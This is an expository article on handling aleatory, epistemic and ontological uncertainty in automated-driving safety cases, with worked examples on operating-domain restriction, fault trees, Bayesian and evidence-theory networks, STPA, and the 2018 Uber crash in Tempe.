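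The discount for calibration is questionable because recall already counts any sign missed through poor calibration as a failure. Herd and Burton want further empirical work on how well the discounted distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. A fair test would be to collect new road images for many networks, label them independently, and check whether about 95% of the intervals contain the recall on those images.

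### What the interval leaves out

The discounted interval is wider because the team thought of two doubts. If nobody suspected that the labelling instructions excluded people sitting on the kerb, the interval would not widen to reflect this. Fauriat made this point in May 2026, remarking that what lies outside a model's specification is not in the error bars at all. Fauriat calls the choice of variables, categories and class of models the "frame". Every calculation takes place within a frame, including those that test how sensitive a result is to its assumptions.

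Any formal check of the frame, which Fauriat expects methodologically minded readers to propose, has a frame of its own. Existing guarantees also depend on a frame. The article's example is conformal prediction, which uses calibration data to draw ranges that contain the right answer at a chosen rate, without assuming a particular probability distribution. The guarantee holds if the cases in use are sufficiently like the calibration data, which the technique cannot establish. Using a larger network or a more rigorous proof does not remove this dependence, because a proof also starts from premises that somebody chose.

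Fauriat also discloses that a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, generated the article's prose. Fauriat chose the direction, selected among many versions and takes responsibility for the result, and says the argument continues a book from 2022. Readers can check each step of the argument, whoever wrote the prose. The citations deserve more care, as the mistaken credit to Walker and colleagues shows, though the language model may not have caused that error.

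The argument does establish that no procedure can certify its own completeness. Fauriat sometimes goes further and writes that the third kind of uncertainty does not admit formal treatment. This doesn't follow, because a calculation can make provision for unlisted events without listing them. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, split the safety contract into two branches. One concerns how the system behaves when the assumptions hold and the other how it behaves when they fail. In ordinary probabilities,

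P(G) = P(A) P(G | A) + P(not A) P(G | not A)

Suppose the assumptions hold 95% of the time, and the function meets its guarantees in 99.5% of those cases. When the assumptions fail, a monitor switches the function off safely in 60% of cases. The function then either meets its guarantees or is switched off safely in 0.945 + 0.030, or about 97.5%, of all cases. Even if the monitor never worked, this total could not fall below 94.5%. Calculating that lower limit doesn't require a list of the ways the assumptions might fail.

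The limit is only as reliable as the two numbers it is based on. An unfamiliar scooter may appear on a clear day in front of a clean camera. Every written assumption then holds, so the case falls into the first branch, but that branch's 99.5% comes from tests without such scooters. Herd and colleagues equate the second branch with scenarios unknown to the developers, which seems too simple. Developers may know that their assumptions fail in heavy snow, and they may overlook something even when all their assumptions hold.

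Only a partial formal treatment is therefore possible. Fauriat's practical advice is compatible with this. Fauriat calls formal tools indispensable and recommends deliberately widening the outcomes considered, as a buffer, where stakes are high or actions irreversible. According to Fauriat, new considerations can enter a frame when somebody outside it points them out or when exploration reveals them. Exploration is a partial answer, because people also choose what to explore, and some experiments on public roads would be too dangerous.

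### Subjective numbers and recorded doubts

Another objection to confidence calculations is that their results depend on inputs that someone has to choose. In the worked example, the 0.99 for representativeness is somebody's judgement. With no doubt about representativeness and the same doubt about labels, the lower end of the interval would be about 98.2% and the component would meet its target. The base rate is a convention, and setting it to 0.9 instead of ½ would raise the estimate from 98.76% to about 99.4%. Burton and Herd concede that such quantitative methods, including those based on Bayesian networks, depend on confidence values that are uncertain and subjective.

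The people who supply the numbers usually also want the system released. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most capable general AI systems, describes writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning. It warns of overconfidence, groupthink and anchoring (staying close to the first number mentioned). It proposes appointing opponents whose goal is to find gaps in the case.

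In *Assurance 2.0*, a method for building safety cases, a reason to doubt some part of the case is called a "defeater". The manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends that developers search for defeaters systematically and document both the doubts and the answers, as safety engineers already do for hazards. Developers can also write a countercase, a full argument that the system is not safe. External reviewers also guard against confirmation bias, but they usually come in periodically and late, whereas developers can record defeaters at every step.

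A defeater for the detector might be "The labellers may have overlooked people sitting on the kerb." *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes several ways to respond. Developers can add a claim about the labelling process, bring in new evidence such as a second round of labelling, or judge that the doubt does not apply. They may then describe their confidence as "adequate", without giving a number.

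A method by Goodenough and others, which Herd and Burton summarise, measures confidence in a claim as the fraction of its identified defeaters that developers have eliminated. If they have eliminated three of five, confidence is 3/5. This fraction measures progress in eliminating defeaters, not a 60% probability that the claim is true, and a team can raise it by identifying fewer defeaters.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a review called Case Credibility Assessment. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), reviewers assess from the top down whether the arguments are suitable and reasonable for the overall objectives, and from the bottom up whether the evidence is credible. Waymo keeps revising both as it monitors its system, so the assessment continues after release.

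These replies let other people challenge the judgements but do not make them objective. A reviewer who reads the entry about the kerb can ask to see the labelling instructions, but could do little with "0.99" alone except propose another number. Reviewers from outside the team may also add doubts that the team would never have had, which is one of Fauriat's two ways of changing a frame. But the log is finite, so a case may still fail because of a defeater that nobody raised, even if the team has answered every recorded one.

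## Can restricting the system keep uncertainty out?

A team can avoid some uncertainty by building a car that does less. If the car drives only where nobody walks, the safety argument needs few claims about how well the detector finds people sitting on the kerb. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) in this way is one form of prevention, the means that Gansch and Adee rank first. Other forms include using familiar parts and simple architectures.

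### Familiar parts and simple designs

Choosing a familiar part mainly reduces epistemic uncertainty. If a brake valve has ten years of field records, engineers already have a good estimate of its failure rate, whereas they would have to test a new valve to get one. But the records cover only the conditions in which customers used the valve, and a familiar part can still behave unexpectedly in new conditions, as Volvo's animal detector did in Australia. Developers also rarely have a well-understood alternative to a neural network for perception, and each time they retrain the network, the old test results are for a slightly different version.

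A simple architecture reduces ontological uncertainty because it has fewer interactions that designers could overlook. Nolte and Maurer (2025) warn in *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* that a system may be unsafe even if every subsystem has passed its safety approval. Suppose a camera may lose an object for one image while it adjusts to a change in light, and the tracking software restarts its count of sightings whenever an object disappears. Each behaviour is acceptable alone, but in a tunnel with evenly spaced lamps, the count may never get high enough for the software to report the car ahead. The number of pairs of components that could interact like this rises from 10 in a system with five components to 190 in a system with 20.

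*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how a limit on steering force can stop a faulty lane-keeping assistant from turning the wheel too hard for any driver to hold. The limit requires no complex perception, and the driver can correct the gentler errors that remain. At Level 3 the driver may be looking away, so perception has to be much more reliable. In their simplified version of BMW's design, Werling and colleagues assume that the voter that triggers emergency braking works exactly as specified, because it is so simple. Simplicity helps least with the main uncertainties, which they locate in the neural-network-based software that tracks objects for each sensor.

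### A motorway traffic jam and a city street

Restricting where and when an automated vehicle operates can reduce all three kinds of uncertainty. Excluding rain reduces aleatory uncertainty by removing a source of chance variation. Using a closed road reduces ontological uncertainty by keeping out many road users that the model may not include. Restriction also reduces epistemic uncertainty because developers can gather more data on each remaining condition. If 12,000 hours of recordings are divided evenly among 120 combinations of road, weather and light, each combination gets 100 hours. With only four combinations, each gets 3,000 hours.

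BMW's Level 3 function drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. An illustrative product definition by Werling and colleagues, which is not the specification of the car on sale, also requires the function to stay in its lane and to ask the driver to take over in rain and before roadworks or an exit.

Driverless taxis, such as those Waymo runs in several US cities in 2026, have a much wider domain. Their operators can choose and map the streets and suspend the service in bad weather, but they cannot exclude the people who use those streets. The surprises in the table are hypothetical examples:

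| | What the traffic-jam limits exclude | Surprises that remain possible | What a city taxi has to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Road users** | Pedestrians and cyclists, whom German law bars from motorways, and oncoming traffic behind the central barrier | A driver gets out of a stopped car, or a motorcyclist rides between the lanes. | People on foot, bicycles, scooters and oncoming traffic |
| **Speed** | Driving above 60 km/h | A fast car reaches the end of the jam and brakes too late. | Similar speeds on many streets, but with traffic crossing |
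| **Manoeuvres** | Lane changes and exits | A stopped vehicle half blocks the lane, or an ambulance needs a path through the jam. | Turns across traffic, and stops at the kerb for passengers |
| **Conditions** | Rain and roadworks | The road throws up spray after the rain has stopped, or roadworks began an hour ago. | Roadworks, and any weather in which the service runs |

The speed limit also helps against objects that nobody has listed. If a car reacts after half a second and then slows by 8 m/s every second, it needs about 26 m to stop from 60 km/h and about 100 m from 130 km/h. The slower car can therefore still stop in time when its sensors detect an obstacle much later, whatever the obstacle is. If it still hits something, it hits with less energy than a faster car would.

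Some rare events remain in the domain because the team accepts them. In one of the framework's examples, a tree falls between the automated car and the vehicle ahead. One tree was reported to have fallen on a German motorway in ten years, so the team cautiously assumes one every five years. It estimates that the automated car would encounter this six times in a billion hours, and that one in ten encounters would cause a severe injury. This gives 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours, compared with 150 severe or fatal injuries for human drivers in the same set of examples, and the team adds no countermeasure.

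### Recognising the edge

The car or its driver must detect when a limit has been reached, and some limits are easier to check than others. Simple switches can confirm that the doors are closed and the seat belts fastened, as the illustrative product definition requires, and the car measures its own speed. Roadworks are harder to check because the map may be out of date and the camera may not recognise the barriers.

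Even a good check can leave much of the risk in place. Suppose it rains for 10% of the driving time, the car overlooks the rain for 5% of that time, and dangerous errors are 100 times as frequent in rain. The function then runs in rain for 0.5% of the total driving time, but more than a third of its dangerous errors happen there. In their analysis of the half-blocked lane, Werling and colleagues assume that this situation and extreme weather are very unlikely to occur together, because the system monitors for such weather. This assumption needs its own evidence. Researchers at the University of York add that a system must both detect a change, such as worse visibility, and work out what it means for safe operation.

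### Writing the domain down

Developers also need a description of the domain to check the car's surroundings against. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, point out that a claim of acceptable safety applies to a function in its intended context, which the ODD specification often records. The specification is usually a list of attributes. ISO 34503, published in 2023, groups these into scenery (such as lanes and junctions), environmental conditions and dynamic elements (such as other vehicles). ASAM OpenODD, from an industry standards body, is a computer-readable format.

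Developers can list operating conditions, for example by forbidding rain or allowing speeds up to 60 km/h. They can also forbid a combination, such as low sun on a wet road, if they think of it. But the list does not include the probability of missing a pedestrian or the reason a condition matters. Developers could instead derive the conditions from recordings, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes, but the description would then have the same gaps as the recordings.

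A domain analysis can also start from what the car should do. Butz, Heinzemann and five colleagues (2020) presented such a framework in *SOCA*. All seven are among the inventors in a Bosch patent application, Rausch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020), *Method for Controlling a Vehicle*, which describes the technique in detail. A program divides a digital map into zones, some of which change size as other road users move. It then works out the possible sequences of events and groups those that require the same behaviour from the car.

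For example, a pedestrian crossing can be divided into three zones: the crossing itself and the pavement on each side. If each zone can be empty, occupied or hidden from view, there are 27 combinations. The car should give way in the 19 that have someone in at least one zone. It should approach slowly in the 7 that have nobody in view but at least one hidden zone, and drive on only when all three zones are empty. Engineers can check that they have covered all 27 combinations, but they could not check a loose collection of scenarios for completeness.

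Rausch and colleagues promise completeness only "with respect to known influence factors". If the engineers sized the pavement zones for someone walking to the crossing within three seconds, each zone extends about 4 m. A scooter at 20 km/h covers about 17 m in that time. A rider 10 m away is outside all three zones, so the car drives on, even though the analysis covers all 27 combinations.

### Causes and probabilities

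Lists and zones do not show how much a restriction would reduce the risk. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) address this in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. They prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to estimate the probabilities from data. Unlike fault trees, these diagrams can represent conditions that depend on each other, such as dense traffic and hidden objects.

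In the first example, the weather affects both the brightness of objects and the camera's ability to detect them. The camera misses 5.5% of all objects, but by the example's probabilities only 4.8% of bright ones. A team might therefore restrict the function to bright scenes. This would work as long as bright scenes are mostly sunny, because it is the sunny weather that lowers the miss rate. If someone made every object bright without changing the weather, the rate would rise to 5.85%. In the network's notation, the 4.8% rate is P(miss | bright) and the 5.85% rate is P(miss | do(bright)), where "do" means that someone sets the brightness from outside. A car restricted to bright scenes would perform poorly in a ski resort, since the camera misses 10.5% of bright objects in snow.

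The probabilities in a second example, with two sensors, imply that the combined system misses about 19 of every 100,000 objects. In dense traffic, which impairs one of the sensors, it misses about 39, or about 13 if the objects are also all close. Restricting the system to traffic jams would therefore select for dense traffic, which makes detection harder, and for close objects, which make it easier, and the team would need to know the effect of both.

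Gansch and colleagues did not take these numbers from a real perception system, and they say the approach still needs validation on real data. A network also cannot represent a cause that the experts leave out. If they had left out the weather, the calculation would have attributed the lower miss rate to brightness.

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a model that combines symbolic rules, probabilities and causal links. The model covers conditions inside the system as well as around it, so engineers could, for example, lower the permitted speed when the lens is dirty. A fixed list of weather and road types would not let them do this. Its intended uses are analysing hazards and checking the system during use, and the paper illustrates it with examples from automated driving. But this model can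 also omit a hazard, and calibrating its probabilities better would not add the missing hazard. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) makes this point about such models in general.

### How much does a restriction buy?

One argument for restriction is that it saves work. Werling and colleagues write that changing the product definition usually has more leverage on risk than any other measure. In one example, a team finds that its planned sensors are unlikely to achieve the failure rate required for automatic lane changes. The team drops the manoeuvre, so it no longer needs further requirements, sensors and tests to make lane changes safe.

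Critics can object that the people who define the domain may overlook the same things as the people who designed the detector. Nolte and colleagues argue that the risk from an open world can be mitigated but not eliminated, and a motorway is still part of that world. This objection is strong against limits that exist only as a list of conditions, but weaker against physical limits such as a central barrier or a low speed, which protect people from some hazards that nobody has described. A team worried about ontological uncertainty should therefore probably prefer physical limits to a longer list of conditions.

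Restrictions also have drawbacks. A function that switches off in rain and at roadworks is less useful, and as Werling and colleagues note, automated driving can improve road safety only if people use it. A restriction may also make the target stricter, because Werling and colleagues require the system to be safer than human drivers in the same domain. Suppose a new limit cuts the system's injury rate to a quarter, but the injury rate of human drivers is also halved under those conditions. Relative to the target, the system has improved by a factor of two, not four. The team must also repeat the hazard analysis, since a new limit can create new hazards, for example by requiring drivers to take over more often.

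Fleet records could show whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks. Before release, the operator of a fleet with a wide domain would publish a list of the situations it expects. Independent reviewers would later count the events missing from the list and work out how many would still have occurred had the cars stayed within a narrower domain. If that domain contained 5% of the driving hours and 5% of the unexpected events, restricting the cars to it would not have made surprises rarer per hour. If it contained the same share of hours but only 0.1% of the events, surprises would have been 50 times rarer per hour.

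Such a comparison assumes that the cars would have detected every limit. The operator of a restricted system would also have to publish how often its cars drove outside their domain without detecting it, and whether anyone was injured there. With both sets of figures, buyers and regulators could compare the surprises avoided with the hours of service lost.

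## Can analysis find what the designers left out?

A restricted car can still meet things its designers never considered, so before release the team also has to search its own models for gaps. Engineers traditionally look for weaknesses in a design with a fault tree. An analyst starts from an unwanted event, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", and works back to basic events, such as a broken camera. Gates connect each event to its causes. At an OR gate any one cause is enough, and at an AND gate all the causes must occur together.

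Suppose a car fails to brake if its camera and lidar both break, or if its brake controller breaks. Each sensor breaks on one trip in 1,000 and the controller on one in 100,000, all independently. The probability that the car fails to brake is then about 0.001 × 0.001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011 per trip. The controller accounts for ten elevenths of that probability, so the team should add a second controller before it buys a better lidar.

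### Why true-or-false gates fit poorly

Low sun might make a detector miss 50 people in 1,000 without breaking the camera, so a fault tree would be wrong if it treated low sun as a certain miss or left it out. An analyst can work around this by inventing a basic event, "the detector fails in this glare", with a probability of 5%, and joining it to low sun at an AND gate. This works for one condition but becomes unwieldy when several conditions affect each other. Gansch and Adee add that a method built around failures is poorly suited to representing human factors or how well a system performs when nothing has failed.

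Fault trees also usually rest on the assumption that basic events are independent, as Adee points out. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of objects in dry weather and 20% in heavy rain, and a tenth of all encounters happen in heavy rain. Each sensor then misses 2.9% on average. Multiplying the averages gives a probability of 0.0008 that both fail together, which is too low, as with the two relays from one batch. The correct probability is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.0041.

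A Bayesian network avoids both problems. Each variable has a table with the probability of each of its states for every combination of its direct causes, or parents. The probability of a complete situation is the product of the matching entries:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

In the example, arrows run from rain to both sensors, and the network yields 0.0041. The drawback is that the tables can be large, and someone has to fill them in. A variable with ten causes, each present or absent, needs 1,024 rows.

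The entries may also be poorly known. Evidence theory deals with this by assigning a mass m to sets of possibilities as well as to single ones. Two sums then bound the probability of any set A:

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A

Belief (Bel) counts only the evidence that points to A, and plausibility (Pl) counts all the evidence compatible with A. Simon, Weber and Iung's *Modelling epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in Bayesian Network for dependability analysis* includes both measures in a network by giving each component a third state, "up or down". If engineers know only that a component works with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, they assign 0.90 to "up", 0.05 to "down" and 0.05 to "up or down". A system that needs two such components then works with a probability between 0.81 and 0.90. In one of the paper's examples,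 the calculated reliability is 0.85 with exact inputs and between 0.82 and 0.87 with imprecise ones.

These repairs handle shared causes and vague numbers, but a missing cause is a harder problem.

### A camera with two classes

Gansch and Adee use a small Bayesian network, combined with evidence theory, to model camera software that classifies objects as cars or pedestrians. They suspect that other objects exist, so they add an "unknown" state to the list of what the camera may encounter. The last row of the table below is calculated from their numbers.

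| Actual object (probability) | Reported as car | Reported as pedestrian | Car or pedestrian | Nothing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (0.6) | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian (0.3) | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Unknown (0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **All objects** | 0.5415 | 0.273 | 0.065 | 0.1105 |

The probabilities in the first column represent aleatory uncertainty, since they describe which object happens to come next. The "car or pedestrian" column, which is never an output of the software, represents the analysts' epistemic uncertainty about what the software will report. The "unknown" row represents ontological uncertainty.

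The belief that the software will report the next object as a car is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.005, or about 0.54. Adding the undecided 0.065 gives a plausibility of about 0.61. For "pedestrian", the bounds are 0.27 and 0.34. More tests with cars and pedestrians would only partly narrow these ranges, because 0.02 of the undecided 0.065 comes from unknown objects. Gansch and Adee call the distinction between epistemic and ontological uncertainty clear in this example, but the column meant for epistemic uncertainty includes this contribution from objects outside the camera's model.

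The last column matters most for safety. The software reports nothing for 0.0405 of all objects because it misses a car or a pedestrian, and for another 0.07 because the object is unknown. Unknown objects cause about 63% of the "nothing" outputs. Even with perfect detection of cars and pedestrians, the camera would still miss 7 objects in 100. This is a good reason to study the road and add classes instead of collecting more images of the existing classes.

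The printed row for unknown objects adds up to only 0.9, presumably by mistake. If the missing 0.1 belongs under "nothing reported", the 63% becomes 66%. If it belongs under "car or pedestrian", the 63% does not change and the plausibility of "car" rises by 0.01. The result depends far more on the assumed frequency of unknown objects, which Gansch and Adee set at 10% of all objects only for illustration. If the frequency were 1%, and cars remained twice as common as pedestrians, unknown objects would cause only about 14% of the "nothing" outputs. More images of cars and pedestrians might then be the better remedy.

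The "unknown" state therefore reserves some probability for omissions, so the team can calculate how much they would matter if they were that common. An engineer who reads the table learns that something may be missing, but not whether to look for kangaroos, scooters or people on the kerb.

### Belief that the answer is not on the list

In the usual form of evidence theory, the empty set has a mass of zero, so one of the listed possibilities must be true. Philippe Smets, who reworked the theory from the late 1980s, dropped this rule. In his open-world reading, mass on the empty set represents belief that the truth lies outside the list.

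The difference shows when two sources conflict. Suppose an unfamiliar scooter with a windscreen approaches. The camera's evidence puts 0.9 on "pedestrian" and 0.1 on "either", while the radar, going by the speed, puts 0.8 on "vehicle" and 0.2 on "either". Combining them means multiplying the masses, and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 falls on a contradiction. There are several rules for what to do with it:

| Rule | Pedestrian | Vehicle | Either | Neither |
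|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dempster:** discard the contradiction and rescale the rest | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0 |
| **Yager:** move it to the whole list | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0 |
| **Smets:** leave it on the empty set | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

Dempster's rule produces a moderately confident "pedestrian" from two sources that strongly disagree. Yager's rule leaves the class undecided but limits it to those on the list, and only Smets's version suggests that the list lacks a class. Smets's version also needs no advance guess about how common unlisted objects are, unlike the "unknown" state. But a broken radar would produce the same 0.72, so an engineer still has to find out why the sources disagree. And if both sensors made the same confident mistake, as the two networks did with the kangaroo, they would barely contradict each other.

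Recent work on cars still uses a closed list. Patel and Jung (2025), in *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, study a car with a lidar that is about to overtake a cyclist on a country road in rain and fog while a truck approaches. They list eleven sources of uncertainty, from the density of the fog to the quality of the training data, and use simulations to derive masses for four outcomes: the lidar software detects a cyclist, detects a truck, misses an object that is there, or reports one that is not. False reports increased with heavier rain, and misses increased with more scattering of the laser light. They combine the evidence with Yager's rule, then rank the sources by their effect on detection using a sensitivity analysis.

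Such a ranking helps a team decide which known problem to tackle first, but it cannot help them identify a twelfth source. The theory also requires the outcomes on the list to exclude each other, yet the software could detect the cyclist and miss the truck at the same moment. An animal that the software mistook for a cyclist would have no clear place on the list either.

### Guided questions for experts

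Some methods search for omissions. One is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook. It treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts draw a diagram of the people and machines that control the system, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for reasons the controller might do any of these. For the pedestrian detector, one entry would be "no brake command while a person is crossing". Possible reasons include a missed detection, or a correct detection followed by a wrong prediction of where the person is going. A fault tree of broken parts would not contain the second.

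Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) write in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* that ISO 21448 recommends exploratory methods such as STPA when engineers do not sufficiently understand how a system interacts with its surroundings. They object that STPA cannot quantify those interactions. This seems a minor drawback in a search for omissions, since a team must find an interaction before measuring it.

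In a case study by Nolte and colleagues, a car drives past parked vehicles, and the analysis reveals that the specification omits hidden areas that may contain pedestrians. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. The remedy is to include hidden areas in the car's model of its surroundings and to specify how the car should drive near them. Nolte and colleagues chose the scenario to illustrate the analysis, so it doesn't show that a team would have found the gap unprompted.

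*Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a dissertation written at Volkswagen, gives experts a more specific procedure. They describe a driving scenario, work out which manoeuvres by the car would be hazardous there, and then ask what in the surroundings could cause the car to make them. Zhu sorts the answers into three types: the presence or absence of something, how it behaves, and how several things interact. Examples might be a missing lane marking, a pedestrian who turns back halfway, and a lorry that hides a cyclist. Each type has a machine-readable form from which testers can derive test cases.

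Zhu applied the procedure in a series of workshops with experts. Working backwards from a bad manoeuvre probably leads people to conditions that they would not have listed from memory. But the answers still come from the experts, so Zhu also uses test drives. A program reconstructs the situations in which an automated test car disengaged, that is, automated driving ended and a person took over. The program uses the car's own record of the objects around it, and first has to correct that record for objects that the car's software missed or detected falsely. The collection would not include situations that the car handled badly without anybody taking over.

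### Scenes that do not fit the model

Adee and colleagues search recordings of ordinary driving for scenes that the experts' model explains badly. For an earlier paper, *Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) asked two lidar specialists to draw a Bayesian network of why a car's lidar software misses other vehicles. In the network, weather affects the road surface and the light, and these affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion (something hides part of the vehicle) and truncation (part of it lies outside the field of view) affect whether the software misses a vehicle. The probabilities came from recordings made by four roof-mounted lidars, mostly on motorways. The network predicted misses with an accuracy of 72 to 76%, depending on which conditions the analysts entered, but the study did not check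 the specialists' list of causes.

The later study tests that list. Adee and colleagues fill in the network using a random 80% of the data, then look for surprises in the rest. For each vehicle in the test data, they look up the probability the network gives the recorded result. That probability is low if, for example, the lidar missed a fully visible vehicle with no reflections nearby. They then calculate a p-value, the share of training records that are at least as improbable. They flag a scene for the experts if more than 5% of its vehicles have p-values below 5%.

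On average this flagged 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for people to look through. In the test for misses, the experts examined 62 scenes and saw a possible new cause in 33 of them. They named dense traffic and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, labelling errors eight times and cars loaded on a trailer five times. They found no explanation in the other 29 scenes, but Adee and colleagues note that a cause may still exist there.

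To check a suggestion, they add it to the network, fill in the tables again and count the flagged scenes. Adding traffic density as a cause of misses reduced the count by about 25%, and adding it as a cause of occlusion reduced it by about 50%, so the experts accepted both. Whether a vehicle was parked or moving raised the count by 29%, and they rejected it. The difference between motorway and city lowered it by 4%, which they called inconclusive because only 863 of 200,508 records came from cities. (Elsewhere the paper puts the whole dataset at about 20,000 records.)

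This is evidence that a search can find an omission, and a telling one, because two specialists had left something as ordinary as dense traffic out of their network. A fall in the number of flagged scenes is only indirect support, though. Adding a variable with randomly shuffled labels would show how much the count can fall by chance. Adee and colleagues warn that traffic density may stand in for some third variable, and that they cannot argue that the network is complete even after many rounds. They could also test only the suggestions for which they had labels, and they had none for cars on trailers.

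The recordings set a further limit, because the search can reveal only unlisted reasons for missing a vehicle that somebody recorded and labelled.

Simulation can add situations that the recordings lack. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents write unusual scenarios and a program runs them in a simulator. A scenario counts as a triggering condition if the simulated vehicle violates a safety constraint at any point during the run. The scenarios describe the world in discrete symbols instead of detailed images, so they are better suited to testing unusual combinations of movements than the effect of a reflective jacket on a camera. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) starts with conditions that are already known. It tests whether a lidar detector that meets its target in one condition also meets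 it in others, and recommends collecting more data where the answer is unclear.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The car recorded no sensor or system failure, and it detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, while it was travelling at about 70 km/h. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the software made of her:

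| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane and stationary in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
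| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because the design, in the NTSB's words, "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". When the software finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for a second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The person in the driver's seat, whose job was to intervene, had been looking down for most of the last six seconds.

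Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, but its test drivers had occasionally met them, and their training had prepared them for it. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. There were also clues at the site, where the central strip had four signs telling pedestrians not to cross and a brick pattern that looked like a path. NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk. By Gansch and Adee's definition the uncertainty was ontological, because the software's model lacked something relevant, yet Uber could have closed the gap by comparing what its test drivers already knew with what the software assumed.

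A fault tree limited to broken parts would not have exposed the problem, because no part broke. Adee and colleagues' lidar network would not have exposed it either, because it is used to find missed objects and the car detected the pedestrian. A similar search for wrongly predicted paths might have exposed it. People in a workshop of the kind Zhu describes would almost certainly have thought of a jaywalking pedestrian. Zhu uses a jaywalker as a standard example, but was writing years after the crash, when it was well known in the field.

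An analysis that named the jaywalking pedestrian might still have missed the danger. The NTSB notes that the software could predict a path across the road for someone it continuously classified as a pedestrian. If a team had simulated a jaywalker and given the planning software a constant, correct classification, the car might have braked and passed the test. The danger arose because the pedestrian's classification kept changing and the software discarded her previous movements at each change. STPA could lead analysts to this combination if they asked why the software might mispredict a person's path and knew how it handled reclassified objects.

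Testing for the omission was easy once engineers knew what to look for. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software, which kept an object's history when its classification changed and included other improvements. Uber reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it.

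### A trial of the methods

Judgements about Tempe are affected by hindsight, and each study described above applies one method to an example that the method's developers chose. A trial comparing the methods could give better evidence. A company with several years of fleet records would give participants the design documents and recordings as they stood before the first release, and independent judges would list the omissions discovered after it. The judges would keep the list secret and exclude publicised crashes, which participants might recognise.

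Teams from outside the company would then receive the same material and the same number of working hours. Some would draw fault trees, and others would use STPA, Zhu's workshops, a statistical search like Adee's or an AI scenario generator. A control group would simply discuss what might go wrong. Each method would need several teams, because one gifted analyst could otherwise make a poor method look good.

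The judges would count how many of the later omissions each team had found, how serious they were, and how many of the team's other warnings turned out to be false alarms. They should give credit only for a description precise enough to act on, such as "the software forgets an object's movement when its class changes", and not for "pedestrians may behave unexpectedly". They would also record whether anybody at the company had known of each omission before release. If most of the omissions turned out to be like the one in Tempe, companies would gain more from asking their test drivers than from a better calculus. The overlap between the teams' lists would help the judges estimate how many omissions all the teams had missed. It would also help companies choose methods, because two methods that find different things are worth paying for together even if neither finds the most on its own.

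## Can a learned component recognise inputs it cannot handle?

Developers will not find every omission before release, and they cannot remove some known weaknesses, such as difficulty with low sun. A car may still avoid harm if its software detects during driving that its output is unreliable. Tolerance combines this detection with the vehicle's response to the warning.

### From a score to a threshold

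A detector can abstain if it has an uncertainty score and a limit on that score. Milin Patel and Rolf Jung of Kempten University of Applied Sciences use a lidar detector of this kind in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, published in October 2026. It is an ensemble of four networks, of a type called PointPillars, that draw boxes around cars and attach a confidence to each box. If at least three networks place a box in nearly the same position, the software merges the boxes into one detection and calculates two scores:

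spatial score = 1 − average overlap between pairs of boxes

existence score = 1 − average confidence of the four networks

A network that finds nothing counts as having zero confidence. Suppose three of four networks find a car, with pairwise overlaps of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The spatial score is 0.2 and the existence score is 1 − 2.4/4 = 0.4. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would accept the detection based on the spatial score but reject it based on the existence score.

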